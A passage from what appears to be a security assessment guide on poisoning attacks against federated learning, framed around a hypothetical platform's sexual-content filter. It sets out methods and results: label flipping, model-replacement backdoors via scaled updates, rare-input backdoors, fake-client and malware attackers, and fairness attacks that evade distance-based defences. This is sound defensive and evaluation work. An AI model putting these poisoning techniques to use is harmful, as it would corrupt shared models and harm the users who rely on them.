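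In the idealised version, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. In the realistic version, the results depended heavily on the data:

| Dataset | Result with random selection and uneven clients |
|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (small pictures) | Several attacks had high average success, but some varied widely between rounds |
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | Some otherwise successful attacks varied widely between rounds |
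| IMDB and AG News (film reviews and news) | Several attacks had high average success, and the stronger ones did little harm to ordinary accuracy |
| Texas100 (hospital records) | One attack, which uses unusual inputs, worked consistently, and three others had much lower success |
| Purchase100 (shopping records) | One attack did well at one malicious share, where ordinary accuracy collapsed, and another mostly failed |

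This is not very reassuring for an image system, because backdoors still worked on some data, including images. An unstable backdoor can also do harm, because a platform releases the model from one round and its users keep that version until the next release. More malicious clients did not always make a backdoor more effective, so an assessor should test several shares of malicious clients, not only the largest.

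Chen and colleagues left their untargeted results out of the paper because they were incomplete, so the two studies hardly overlap. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted attacks at realistically small shares, while Chen and colleagues tested backdoors at shares 100 to 1,000 times the 0.01% limit for model poisoning. Neither study shows what 100 hacked phones in a million could do to one sensitive label, so a platform would have to test that itself.

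### Fake accounts

Creating fake clients is much cheaper than taking over real phones, which the cost argument assumes the attacker has to do. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) points out that free software can imitate many Android phones on one computer, and that the attacker fully controls each of them without having to get past antivirus software.

Shejwalkar and colleagues leave fake clients out of their limits because they assume that production systems block them. They argue that a provider with millions of fake accounts should improve its checks before using federated learning, and cite a 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts that year. The advice is sensible, but a social platform may not be able to follow it completely. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) gives Facebook and Twitter as examples of platforms where fake clients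 are a realistic threat.

Mozaffari and colleagues compared the two kinds of attacker on CIFAR10 with 1,000 real clients. They assumed that an infected device costs $1 and that only one in 100 already runs the app in question. An attacker who needs 100 real clients then has to buy 10,000 devices, whereas 100 fake clients cost $100. The server in these tests used the median of the updates, and the attacks were untargeted:

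| Malicious clients | Share of all clients | Assumed cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | 10% | $112 | 49.0% |
| 100 real | 10% | $10,000 | 33.1% |
| 251 fake | 20% | $251 | 32.8% |
| 249 fake, 1 real | 20% | $250 | 13.3% |
| 200 real | 20% | $20,000 | 10.6% |

Each real client did more damage than a fake one, because the attacker could use real clients' data to design its updates. But 251 fake clients did as much damage as 100 real ones at about a fortieth of the price. These prices are assumptions, and they leave out the cost of getting past a check that each client is a genuine phone. In the mixed attack, data from a single real client made the fake ones almost as harmful as real ones. An assessor therefore should not assume that an attacker using fake clients lacks knowledge of real data.

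*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018), an early paper on fake clients, states that a targeted attack succeeds only if the attacker has more influence on the chosen class than all the honest clients together. Few honest clients have examples of a rare label. If only 10,000 of a million clients hold sexual pictures, an attacker with 100 clients controls 0.01% of the federation but about 1% of the clients that train the model on that label. The comparison is rough, because training on other pictures also changes how the model treats sexual ones, but it suggests that measuring an attacker by its share of all clients understates the threat to a rare label.

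### Attackers who do not coordinate

Many attacks on robust aggregation rules require the malicious clients to exchange information in each round, which creates traffic that a firewall may detect. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) report in *XFED* that this exchange is unnecessary. In their scenario, malware spreads to phones through a malicious app or a corrupted software update. Each copy then acts alone, using only the data on its phone and the models the server has sent it, without access to information about which aggregation rule the server uses.

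With 20% of clients malicious, the attack lowered accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 95% to about 14% under plain averaging. Accuracy fell by about 12 points when the server used the median, and by about 7 points under FLTrust, a defence that compares updates with one the server computes from a small set of trusted examples. On MNIST, 5% of clients were enough to defeat five of the defences. The attack also outperformed most other attacks in a simulation of 50,000 clients in which the server picked 500 per round.

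Mouri and colleagues dispute Shejwalkar and colleagues' claim that plain averaging is enough to protect a real system. Their experiments do not test that claim, because the smallest share of compromised clients they tried was 1%, 100 times the limit for model poisoning. The disagreement is about whether malware could reach such shares. Mouri and colleagues cite Triada, Joker and Stuxnet, which show that malware can spread silently, but not that it could infect one in 20 of the phones in a particular federation and take control of the training program on each.

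Still, the scenario weakens part of the cost argument. An attacker who does not need to coordinate its phones does not have to pay to run a network of them, and one corrupted update to a popular app could infect many phones at once. The price per phone then hardly matters, and the attack is limited by the number of people who have the app. An assessor also cannot take a lack of suspicious communication between clients as evidence that they are honest.

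### An example threat model

A hypothetical platform trains its sexual-content filter on a million clients, using 1,000 in each round and weighting them equally. It estimates that 20,000 of the clients are fake accounts and that a check for genuine phones keeps nine in ten of these accounts out of training. The platform considers three attackers, who all want the filter to classify explicit pictures as harmless but work normally on everything else.

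| | Users who mislabel pictures | Operator of fake accounts | Malware on real phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can change | Labels on its own pictures | The update | The update |
| What it sees of the model | Only the released filter | The current parameters, whenever the server picks one of its clients | The current parameters, whenever the server picks an infected phone |
| What data it has | Its own pictures | Public pictures and some stolen ones | Pictures on the infected phones |
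| Does it know the aggregation rule? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| When it acts | Once before each training run | Whenever the server picks one of its clients | Whenever the server picks an infected phone |
| Malicious clients | 1,000 (0.1%) | 2,000 (0.2%) | 100 (0.01%) |
| Rounds with at least one | 63% | 86% | 9.5% |
| Larger number to test as well | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |

The numbers for mislabelling users and malware are Shejwalkar and colleagues' limits. Because these limits are rough judgements, the platform also tests ten times those numbers. For fake accounts, the larger number is how many the platform would face if its check for genuine phones failed completely. The platform assumes that every attacker knows the aggregation rule, since a defence that depends on secrecy could fail after one leak.

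The threat model doesn't cover an insider who controls the server, so the platform has to stop such an insider by other means. The platform also has to revise the threat model when circumstances change. If a popular app turned out to contain malware, for example, the platform would have to replace its assumption of 100 infected phones with an estimate of how many of its users had installed that app.

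## Testing an image model for induced misclassification

The damage an attacker can do to one image label depends largely on how much of a client the attacker controls. A user who can only mislabel photographs can make the model confuse two classes, while malware that has taken over the training software can plant a backdoor in a single round. A test has to cover both kinds of attacker. Almost all the evidence about them comes from simulations that researchers have run on public image datasets since 2018.

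### Swapping the labels of two classes

In targeted label flipping, a malicious client relabels its images of a source class as a target class. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, using CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They divided the images evenly among 50 clients. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five clients at random and averaged their models.

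When the malicious clients relabelled dogs as cats, recall on dogs fell by these amounts, averaged over ten runs:

| Malicious clients | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall lost, in points | 0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |

Without an attack, the model recognised about 69% of the dogs, but with 40% of clients malicious it recognised none. Overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs make up a tenth of the test pictures, so losing all of them should have lowered accuracy by about seven points. The drop was smaller because the poisoned model got more of the other pictures right, probably cats that the unpoisoned model mistook for dogs. Another set of results shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with recall falling by 6 points on dogs, rising by 3 on cats, and hardly changing for the other eight classes.

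Something similar could happen to a sexual-content filter. If clients relabel explicit pictures as harmless, the filter will probably also flag fewer harmless pictures, which an operator could mistake for an improvement.

*A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) cites a 10% fall in recall on Fashion-MNIST, with 4% of clients malicious, as evidence that a few clients can induce misclassification. For the dog class, recall fell by 3.2 points with the same share and did not fall with 2%. Even 2% is twenty times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning. But every honest client in the dog test held about 100 correctly labelled images of dogs, so these results may understate the threat to a rare label.

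Tolpegin and colleagues also tried several pairs of classes. In four of six comparisons, relabelling planes as birds did the most damage, even though the unpoisoned model mistook only 16 planes for birds, compared with 200 dogs for cats. An assessor therefore can't assume that the worst case is the label a filter already confuses with "sexual content".

### When the malicious clients take part

Poisoning early in training did little lasting harm. When malicious clients stopped after round 75, recall recovered quickly and the final model was about as good as an unpoisoned one, although a few CIFAR-10 runs needed 50 to 100 extra rounds to reach that level.

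When they started at round 75 instead, recall swung from round to round with the number of malicious clients the server had just picked. If that number rose by three or four between one round and the next, recall could fall by 40 to 60 points, and it recovered just as fast when the number dropped. Tolpegin and colleagues therefore sorted their final results by whether the last round happened to include a malicious client:

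| Relabelling | Final recall, at least one malicious client in the last round | Final recall, none |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs as cats | 57.5% | 73.1% |
| Planes as birds | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| Cars as trucks | 77.3% | 89.4% |
| Trousers as dresses | 84.3% | 96.3% |
| Coats as shirts | 51.5% | 89.6% |
| Shirts as T-shirts | 49.8% | 73.2% |

If five of 50 clients are malicious and each round picks five clients at random, about 42% of rounds include at least one malicious client. An assessor who measured recall on coats only after the last round could get about 52% or about 90%, depending on whether that round included a malicious client.

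Recall could fall by more than 20 points when malicious clients made up at least 10% of the federation and made themselves available more often than honest clients in the later rounds.

### Replacing the model with one multiplied update

An attacker can do far more with a single client by controlling its training software than by only mislabelling its pictures. Mislabelling alone produces an update of ordinary size, and averaging it with other clients' updates shrinks its effect. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that an attacker who controls the software can cancel the averaging by multiplying the update, a method they called model replacement.

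Suppose ten clients have equal weight and the model has one parameter, currently 5. Training has almost settled, so the nine honest updates are small and add up to roughly zero. The attacker has trained a version of the model with a backdoor, in which the parameter is 7. If the attacker sends the true difference, 2, the average is 0.2 and the new value is 5.2, which honest clients will soon pull back towards 5. If the attacker sends 20, the average is 2 and the new value is 7, so the server has replaced its own model with the attacker's.

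The same sum works for every parameter at once. If $v$ is the list of parameters the attacker wants, then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{10}\left(10\,(v - w_t) + \sum_{k=1}^{9}\Delta_k\right) = v + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{9}\Delta_k \approx v$$

The approximation holds only while the honest updates nearly cancel out. Early in training, the nine honest clients might each send 1, making the average 2.9 and the new parameter value 7.9. Large honest updates in the following rounds then overwrite the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted very early soon disappeared, while those planted late tended to last.

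The image test used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, and the server picked 10 at random each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes. The attacker did not have to alter any photographs after training, because these features were already part of the scene. In the main experiment, the server picked one malicious client in one round. The next model labelled almost all the chosen cars as birds, and its overall accuracy did not fall.

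The backdoor then faded over later rounds. The striped wall worked better than green paint, perhaps because green cars looked more like the honest clients' pictures. When the attacker controlled several clients over 100 rounds, an attacker with 1% of the federation had about the same success as one with 20% who only poisoned the clients' data.

A word-prediction test in the same paper used more realistic numbers. It had about 80,000 clients, and the server picked 100 at random each round. With eight malicious clients, the attack had an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. Eight in 80,000 is 0.01%, the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning on phones. The server would have picked one of the eight about once in those 100 rounds. The task was text, but averaging works the same way for an image model, so a tiny malicious share gives little assurance of safety unless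 the server caps the size of updates.

### Backdoors on rare pictures

Honest clients normally undo a backdoor without knowing about it. If the model labels a green car "bird" and an honest client has a picture of that car labelled "car", training on the picture pushes the parameters back towards the correct label. Honest updates don't contain this correction if no honest client has such a picture.

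*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that uses rare inputs. It defines a rare input as one whose probability in the clients' data is above zero but at most some small $p$. The probability must be above zero because pictures unlike anything in the data are easier to detect. In the CIFAR-10 test, the server used 10 of 200 clients per round, and the malicious clients labelled Southwest Airlines planes, which the dataset did not contain, as trucks. In another test, with 10 of 1,000 clients per round, they gave pictures of people in traditional dress an unrelated label.

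In Wang and colleagues' tasks, 0.5% to 1% of clients were enough to plant the backdoor, or one or two clients in the plane task. The malicious clients took part either at fixed intervals or whenever the server drew them at random. Less frequent participation slowed the attack, but the backdoor still took hold if training ran long enough. Mislabelled pictures alone could plant it, although data poisoning had failed in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' one-round test. This matters for a platform because any user can mislabel pictures.

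They then gave some of the rare pictures, correctly labelled, to honest clients. The attack weakened in all five tasks as honest clients held more of these pictures, though it was still fairly strong when they held half. This is good evidence that rare inputs are vulnerable because they lack corrections from honest clients. It also suggests that collecting correctly labelled examples of unusual explicit pictures, such as those in an uncommon drawing style, and adding them to training would be a partial remedy, though only for the kinds of picture that somebody thinks to collect.

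Defences can worsen the shortage of corrections by rejecting honest updates. When ten honest clients held correctly labelled Southwest planes, the Krum rule never accepted an update from any of them, because their updates looked as unusual as the attacker's. A test of a robust aggregation rule should therefore include honest clients with rare pictures and measure how well the model classifies those pictures.

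Wang and colleagues also proved that checking whether a network labels every possible input correctly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They constructed networks whose backdoor covers such a tiny part of the possible inputs that a search guided by gradients would almost certainly miss it. They also proved that, under a technical condition, a model open to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a finished model, is open to backdoors too.

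These are worst-case results, and a particular backdoor may be easy to find. But they mean that if a test finds no backdoor, that is only weak evidence about features the assessor did not try.

### Untargeted attacks within the normal spread

An attacker who wants to make the whole service worse has to get past servers that reject extreme updates, but those servers still have to accept the normal variation among honest updates. Zhao, Shi and colleagues argue in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* that malicious updates can stay within that variation and still lower accuracy, because small pushes in a harmful direction add up over many rounds.

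Baruch and colleagues published an early attack of this kind in 2019. According to Zhao and colleagues, it has little effect in large federations of devices, mainly because the server seldom picks a malicious client. Their own attacker may control up to half of the working devices, far more than is realistic for phones. The attack in *PCDM* (2026) has the same untargeted goal, but its attacker has less access and can change only the clients' training pictures, which a generative model supplies.

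An assessor can detect the decline only by comparing the run with unpoisoned training over many rounds, because no single update or round looks wrong.

### Simulated clients and industrial images

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly extended the older attacks. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combined class swapping with simulated clients. Its federation had 50 real clients, 20 of them malicious. Each malicious client ran five simulated ones, so 100 simulated clients and 30 honest ones took part in every round. The attack aimed to make the model label class 1 as class 7, which on handwritten digits means labelling ones as sevens. It succeeded on 92% of the targeted images on MNIST, 80% on Fashion-MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10.

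Success is not surprising when honest clients are outnumbered more than three to one and the attack runs in the last 50 rounds, just before measurement. The more useful finding is that the simulated clients trained on altered pictures of the target class with correct labels, so even a server that could check labels would have found nothing wrong. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) treats simulated clients as a way to amplify poisoning rather than a form of poisoning. A test can follow this by repeating each attack with more simulated clients.

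*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) attacked models that inspect steel surfaces, power lines and material textures. The server sampled 10 of 20 clients per round, and 40% of the clients were malicious from round 50 until training ended at round 200. The malicious clients trained a generator to produce pictures that resemble the source class but carry the target label. On average, the poisoned models assigned the target label to 84% of source-class pictures. The abstract presents this figure as the gain over earlier attacks, but the results section gives the gain as 16 to 31 percentage points.

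Overall accuracy fell by about 9 points on average, which an inspector would probably notice. Each dataset has only four to six classes, so ruining accuracy on one of them is bound to lower overall accuracy. As Liu and colleagues point out, this effect shrinks as the number of classes grows, so the same attack would be harder to see on a platform with hundreds of labels.

*Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes an attack in which malicious clients use an image-editing model to add a natural feature, such as black sunglasses on a person, to pictures they already have, so they no longer need to find rare photographs. They then teach the shared model to react to that feature. An assessor can use the same kind of software to make pairs of test pictures that differ only in the feature.

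The set-ups vary so much that the success rates mean little without them:

| | Clients | Picked per round | Malicious | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolpegin and colleagues | 50 | 5, at random | 10% | Recall on dogs fell by 7.9 points |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | 100 | 10, at random | One client, picked once | Nearly all chosen cars labelled "bird" |
| Wang and colleagues | 200 | 10, at random or with attackers at fixed intervals | 0.5% to 1% | Southwest planes labelled "truck" |
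| Zhu and colleagues | 50 real, 100 simulated | All | 40% of real clients, plus all simulated ones | 64% to 92% of chosen images mislabelled |
| Liu and colleagues | 20 | 10, sampled by the server | 40% | 84% of source-class images mislabelled |

Mouri and colleagues write that a real attack typically requires about 20% of clients to be malicious. That figure fits the results for swapping common classes, but the backdoor attacks in the table needed 1% or less. The two recent attacks on whole classes used 40% or more, so their high success rates are not evidence that such attacks now work with fewer clients. When Chen and colleagues retested backdoors with uneven and unreliable clients, the results were also much less consistent than in the original papers.

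### A test for one sensitive label

The hypothetical platform's sexual-content filter has a million clients, 1,000 of which take part in each round. The platform wants to know whether its three attackers (users who mislabel pictures, an operator of fake accounts, and malware) could get explicit pictures past the filter.

Simulating a million clients may take too much computing power. The platform can simulate 10,000 instead, provided it still picks 1,000 per round and keeps the malicious share the same. One malicious client in 10,000 then appears in 10% of rounds with a thousandth of the weight, much as 100 in a million would. If the simulation picked only 10 clients per round, that client would have a tenth of the weight whenever it appeared, 100 times too much. The smaller simulation has less variety among honest clients. If about 1% of real phones hold explicit pictures, the platform should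 give such pictures to only about 1% of the simulated clients.

The assessor needs four sets of test pictures, none of which any client has trained on:

- ordinary explicit pictures, to measure recall;
- explicit pictures with the feature that activates the backdoor, to measure attack success;
- explicit pictures of rare kinds, to measure recall on each kind;
- harmless pictures, some with the same feature, to measure false positives.

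A recall of 90% measured on 1,000 different pictures is accurate to about two percentage points either way. Published tests have often used fewer different pictures. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photographs. The power-line test set in *PoiCGAN* has 20 pictures of birds' nests, so each picture changes the recall by five percentage points.

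The assessor first trains the model several times without an attacker and measures all four sets, so that ordinary mistakes do not count as attack success. Zhao and colleagues define attack success as one minus the model's accuracy, so a model with 80% accuracy would score 20% with no attacker. In one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, a failed backdoor still scored 10% because a tenth of the pictures really were birds.

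**Attacks.** The next runs use the numbers from the threat model, scaled down to 10,000 clients:

| Attacker | Attack to simulate | Malicious clients | Larger number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who mislabel pictures | Relabel explicit pictures as harmless, first all of them and then only a rare kind | 10 | 100 |
| Operator of fake accounts | Model replacement with a backdoor | 20 | 200 |
| Malware on real phones | Model replacement with a backdoor | 1 | 10 |

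If the filter has several harmless labels, such as "swimwear" and "medical", the label-flipping runs should try more than one as the target. The platform should add an untargeted attack only if it also expects an attacker who wants the whole service to fail. Each attack should run against plain averaging first, even if the real server uses a defence. An attack that fails against plain averaging may contain a programming error, in which case its failure against the defence would not show that the defence works.

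*Federated Art Chase* (2026), a study of a model that classifies drawings, trains the model with 0%, 10%, 30%, 50% and 100% of its ten clients malicious. The 100% run is a useful extra check because it shows the most the attack could do. The study also has a weakness to avoid, which is that it draws a new set of malicious clients for each share. Clients 4, 5 and 8 are malicious at 30%, but clients 0, 1, 2, 8 and 9 are malicious at 50%. A difference between those runs could come from the larger share or from whose drawings the attacker controlled. Keeping the first three clients malicious and adding two more would remove that doubt.

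**Repeats.** Each run involves chance in the starting parameters, the choice of malicious clients and the server's picks. If recall varies between runs with a standard deviation of $s$ points, and the assessor makes $k$ runs with the attack and $k$ without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

With $s = 3$ and ten runs of each kind, the standard error is 1.3 points, and a loss of about 3 points can be distinguished from chance. With three runs of each kind, the loss must be at least about 7 points. Using the same random choices in each pair of attacked and unattacked runs usually narrows the range.

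The assessor reports the average and variation over the last tenth of training, as Chen and colleagues do, and adds the result from the worst round, since the platform might release that model. The assessor can also report rounds with a malicious client separately from those without one, as in the table of final recall for dogs and coats. If recall is poor only in the rounds with a malicious client, a few honest rounds before release may repair it. To find out, the assessor can continue training with honest clients alone and count the rounds until recall returns to the baseline. In the main runs, attackers should stay active until the end, because stopping them early will make almost any model look safe.

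Before seeing any results, the platform should decide how much recall it is willing to lose, for example three points on ordinary explicit pictures and five on any rare kind. An average across kinds would hide a backdoor that affects only one of them. Giving the attacker every copy of the rare pictures tests only the attacker's best case, so the assessor should repeat the test with some correctly labelled copies on honest clients. Comparing the two results shows how much of the danger comes from gaps in the training data, which the platform may be able to fill.

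## Testing whether a few clients can make the model unfair

An attacker who wants a model to treat one group worse has to train for that result. Attacks that only lower accuracy harm almost everyone, so they are easy to notice and do little to widen the gap between groups. Meerza and Liu ran five such attacks against a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. Accuracy fell from 91% to between 49% and 55%, but the difference in recall between men and women rose only from 23 points to between 24 and 32. Their attack, EAB-FL, widened the difference to 41 points in the main test and left accuracy at 88%.

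### A wider gap at the same accuracy

A fairness attack looks for the widest gap between groups among models that are still about as accurate as an honest one. Trivedi and colleagues write this as an objective with a constraint:

$$\max_{w_k,\;k \in B}\; \sum_{k \in B} \omega_k\, F_k(w_k) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad A(w_k) \ge A_{\text{honest}} - \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } k \in B$$

Here $B$ is the set of malicious clients and $w_k$ is the model that client $k$ trains. $F_k$ is that model's equal opportunity gap, which ranges from 0 to 1, and $\omega_k$ is the weight the server gives the client. The objective includes this weight because a very unfair model does no harm if the server gives it no weight. $A(w_k)$ is the model's accuracy, $A_{\text{honest}}$ is the accuracy of a model trained without an attack, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest loss of accuracy the attacker will accept.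 An attack on accuracy has no such constraint because its aim is to lower accuracy.

Even a small $\varepsilon$ lets the attacker greatly increase the error rate of a small group. If a group makes up a share $s$ of the test pictures and results for everyone else stay the same, the group's error rate can rise by up to $\varepsilon / s$. If $\varepsilon$ is half a percentage point, that is 10 points for a group with 5% of the pictures and 50 points for a group with 1%. Overall accuracy is therefore least informative about the smallest groups.

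Kasyap and colleagues replace the constraint with a trade-off. Their malicious client minimises

$$\ell(w) - \lambda M(w)$$

where $\ell(w)$ is the ordinary training error, $M(w)$ is a measure of unfairness such as the demographic parity gap, and $\lambda$ sets how much the client values unfairness relative to accuracy. Subtracting $M$ rewards the client for a wider gap. Because this version sets no lower limit on accuracy, a test has to measure whether accuracy really stays high.

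### One client against eight classes

The attack in *Attacks on fairness in Federated Learning* favoured two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 over the other eight, with one malicious client among 3, 10 or 30. The client trained a model on those two classes alone, estimated what the honest clients would send, and sent an update that cancelled theirs out, much like the model replacement that Bagdasaryan and colleagues described. These are the accuracies without an attack and with an attack that began in round 80:

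| Clients | Two favoured classes | Eight other classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.5% → 93.4% | 90.7% → 0.3% | 91.0% → 18.9% |
| 10 | 94.4% → 91.6% | 90.2% → 0.7% | 91.0% → 18.9% |
| 30 | 91.3% → 87.1% | 85.7% → 0.1% | 86.9% → 17.5% |

Any operator would notice a fall from 87% to 17.5%, so this attack does not meet the constraint above. The conditions also favoured the attacker, because every client took part in every round, the honest clients had similar data, and the server used plain averaging without a defence.

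An attacker needs a very large update to cancel out the updates from 29 honest clients. If the desired change is as large as an honest update but at right angles to it, the malicious update must be $\sqrt{30^2 + 29^2}$, or about 42, times as large as an honest one. A server that caps the size of updates should therefore stop most of the attack, although the study did not test this.

### EAB-FL on faces and census records

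Meerza and Liu designed EAB-FL to work with updates of ordinary size. A malicious client first trains honestly. It then picks the examples of the favoured group in its data that most harm predictions for the targeted group, and trains on them again. It changes mainly the parts of the network that matter little for the favoured group, and a penalty keeps the result close to the honest update. The client does not alter any examples or labels.

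They tested the attack on two sets of face photographs, CelebA and UTK Faces, and on Adult Income, a set of census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The server used plain averaging:

| | CelebA | UTK Faces | Adult Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | Men and women | White and non-white people | White and non-white people |
| Clients | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Clients in each round | 30 | 12 | 16 |
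| Average number malicious in each round | 3 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Recall gap, in points | 23 → 41 | 24 → 38 | 25 → 41 |
| Accuracy | 91% → 88% | 87% → 84% | 83% → 80% |

This is much better evidence of a hidden attack. An operator with a reliable baseline would notice a loss of three points, but Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that providers rarely have such a baseline. An uneven mix of groups across clients helped the attacker but was not essential, since the gap on CelebA still reached 35 points when the groups were spread almost evenly.

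It is less clear how many malicious clients the attack needs. In their main results for CelebA, Meerza and Liu report a gap of 41 points when 10% of the participating clients are malicious. They report the same gap at 30% in a separate test of different shares of malicious clients, so the 10% figure is not settled.

Attackers who could only add false training examples were far less effective. Meerza and Liu adapted two such attacks from ordinary machine learning. Under plain averaging, these widened the recall gap by one to five points and lowered accuracy by four to ten points. Users who mislabel their own pictures are therefore probably a smaller threat to fairness than malware that controls the training program. The extra computing EAB-FL requires would not stop such malware. EAB-FL took 3.4 seconds per round on a data-centre processor, compared with 1.9 for honest training, and Meerza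 and Liu estimate it would take about 15 seconds on a recent phone.

### What "up to 90%" measures

Kasyap and colleagues report that a single malicious client raised bias by up to 90%. They used ten clients, one or two of them malicious, and trained small networks on five sets of tabular records. The table gives the demographic parity gap in percentage points under plain averaging, when the records were divided among clients at random:

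| Records | No attack | One malicious client | Two malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 37.1 | 44.3 | 49.8 |
| Law | 0.3 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| KDD | 15.0 | 18.6 | 19.3 |
| Default | 10.8 | 12.9 | 20.1 |
| Bank | 9.9 | 10.8 | 13.5 |

One malicious client widened the gap by between 0.9 and 7.2 points, and accuracy changed by less than three points in every case.

The 90% comes from the KDD records, in a test where the server and clients used a fairness method called FairTrade. The gap there rose from 0.001 to 0.010, which is 0.9 percentage points. Kasyap and colleagues divide the rise by the gap after the attack:

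$$\frac{0.010 - 0.001}{0.010} = 90\%$$

Dividing by the gap before the attack, as most readers would expect, would give 900%. Both gaps are close to zero, so neither percentage describes the harm well. By the same formula, the increase on the Adult records under plain averaging is only 16%, although it is eight times as large in points. Trivedi and colleagues repeat the 90% figure as evidence of the threat without mentioning how small the gap was.

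The attack had a much larger effect when the records were divided by a personal attribute, so that different clients served different kinds of people. This division is more like that among real banks or hospitals than a random one is. Under plain averaging, one malicious client widened the gap between the groups from 31 to 59 points, and two widened it to 99, so nearly everyone in one group got the positive answer and almost nobody in the other did. However, accuracy fell from 72% to 60% with one malicious client and to 50% with two, so the attack was not hidden.

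Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. With the Krum rule, which keeps a single update in each round, the gap on the Adult records was 26.7 points without an attack and 38.3 with one malicious client. But Kasyap and colleagues report that Krum did not select the update their attack produced. If so, the attack can hardly have caused the increase. They averaged ten runs but do not report how much the runs varied, and they mention a test with 50 clients without giving its results.

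### Why defences based on distance can miss it

Krum, the median and similar rules are designed to limit the influence of updates that lie far from the others, but a fairness attack can succeed with an update that lies close to them. Suppose one parameter controls how strongly a feature more common in women's photographs counts towards "sexual content". Four honest clients with different users change it by -0.3, -0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A malicious client changes it by -0.25, which is within the honest range. The median change moves from 0.05 to -0.1, so the parameter decreases instead of increasing. Repeating this small change over many rounds can create a gap in how women's and men's photographs are classified, even though no single update is unusual.

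Meerza and Liu tested four defences on CelebA. With SparseFed, which limits the size of updates, the recall gap still exceeded 35 points. Krum rejected some malicious updates, but the gap stayed above 30 points in most cases. Neither LoMar, which compares each update with its neighbours, nor FLDetector, which compares each update with a prediction based on earlier rounds, detected the attack.

Two networks can have the same accuracy and very different parameters, so Trivedi and colleagues are wrong to argue that a malicious update must look normal because the attacker keeps accuracy normal. In EAB-FL, the malicious update stays close to the honest one because the attack's objective penalizes the distance between them. Kasyap and colleagues' objective has no such penalty, so a rule based on distance may catch their attack in some federations. An assessor should record how far the malicious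 updates are from the honest ones in each test.

### Why fairness-aware training did not remove it

Several methods try to reduce the gap during training. q-FFL gives more weight to clients whose data the model handles badly, and GIFAIR-FL penalises differences in error. FedFB adjusts how training samples the groups, and FairFed changes clients' weights according to how their own gaps compare with the overall one. Meerza and Liu ran EAB-FL against all four. The table shows the recall gap in points without and with the attack:

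| Method | CelebA | UTK Faces | Adult Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 23 → 41 | 24 → 38 | 25 → 41 |
| q-FFL | 19 → 36 | 18 → 33 | 22 → 39 |
| GIFAIR-FL | 19 → 33 | 17 → 31 | 21 → 38 |
| FairFed | 16 → 31 | 17 → 28 | 18 → 29 |
| FedFB | 15 → 31 | 16 → 30 | 19 → 32 |

All four methods reduced the gap under attack, by up to 12 points, but each attacked model was still less fair than one trained by plain averaging without an attacker. The methods assume that unfairness comes from uneven data and that every client cooperates. A malicious client can ignore any fairness rule for local training, and it computes a new harmful update each time the server picks it.

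FairFed is also weak when clients have similar data because, as Kasyap and colleagues explain, it gives them all nearly the same score and so nearly the same weight. When the Adult records were divided randomly among clients, one malicious client raised the demographic parity gap from 36.8 to 44.2 points under FairFed, almost the same increase as under plain averaging.

FairTrade did much better. Its clients train under a fairness constraint while the method searches for a balance between fairness and accuracy. On the same records, its gap rose from 2.0 to 4.9 points with one malicious client and to 8.4 with two. Even the attacked model was far fairer than the unattacked model under plain averaging, and it had almost the same accuracy. When Kasyap and colleagues also ran EAB-FL against FairTrade on these records with one malicious client, the gap was 3.3 points and accuracy fell from 71%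 to 67%. Fairness-aware training can therefore give some protection against these attacks. However, they tested FairTrade only on tabular records, so their results do not show how well it would protect an image model.

### GuardFed's reference model

An attacker can target both accuracy and fairness. In *GuardFed*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined an attack in which malicious clients swapped the group labels in their data, so that women appeared as men and men as women, with one in which they sent updates that damaged accuracy. Either every malicious client carried out both attacks, or some carried out one and the rest carried out the other.

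Their defence requires the server to hold a small set of trustworthy records that include people's groups. In the experiments the server had 1% of the original training data and generated synthetic records amounting to another 4%. It trained its own reference model on this set, with weights that balance the groups, and gave each client a trust score:

$$\text{trust}_k = \max(0, \cos\theta_k)\; e^{-\tau F_k}$$

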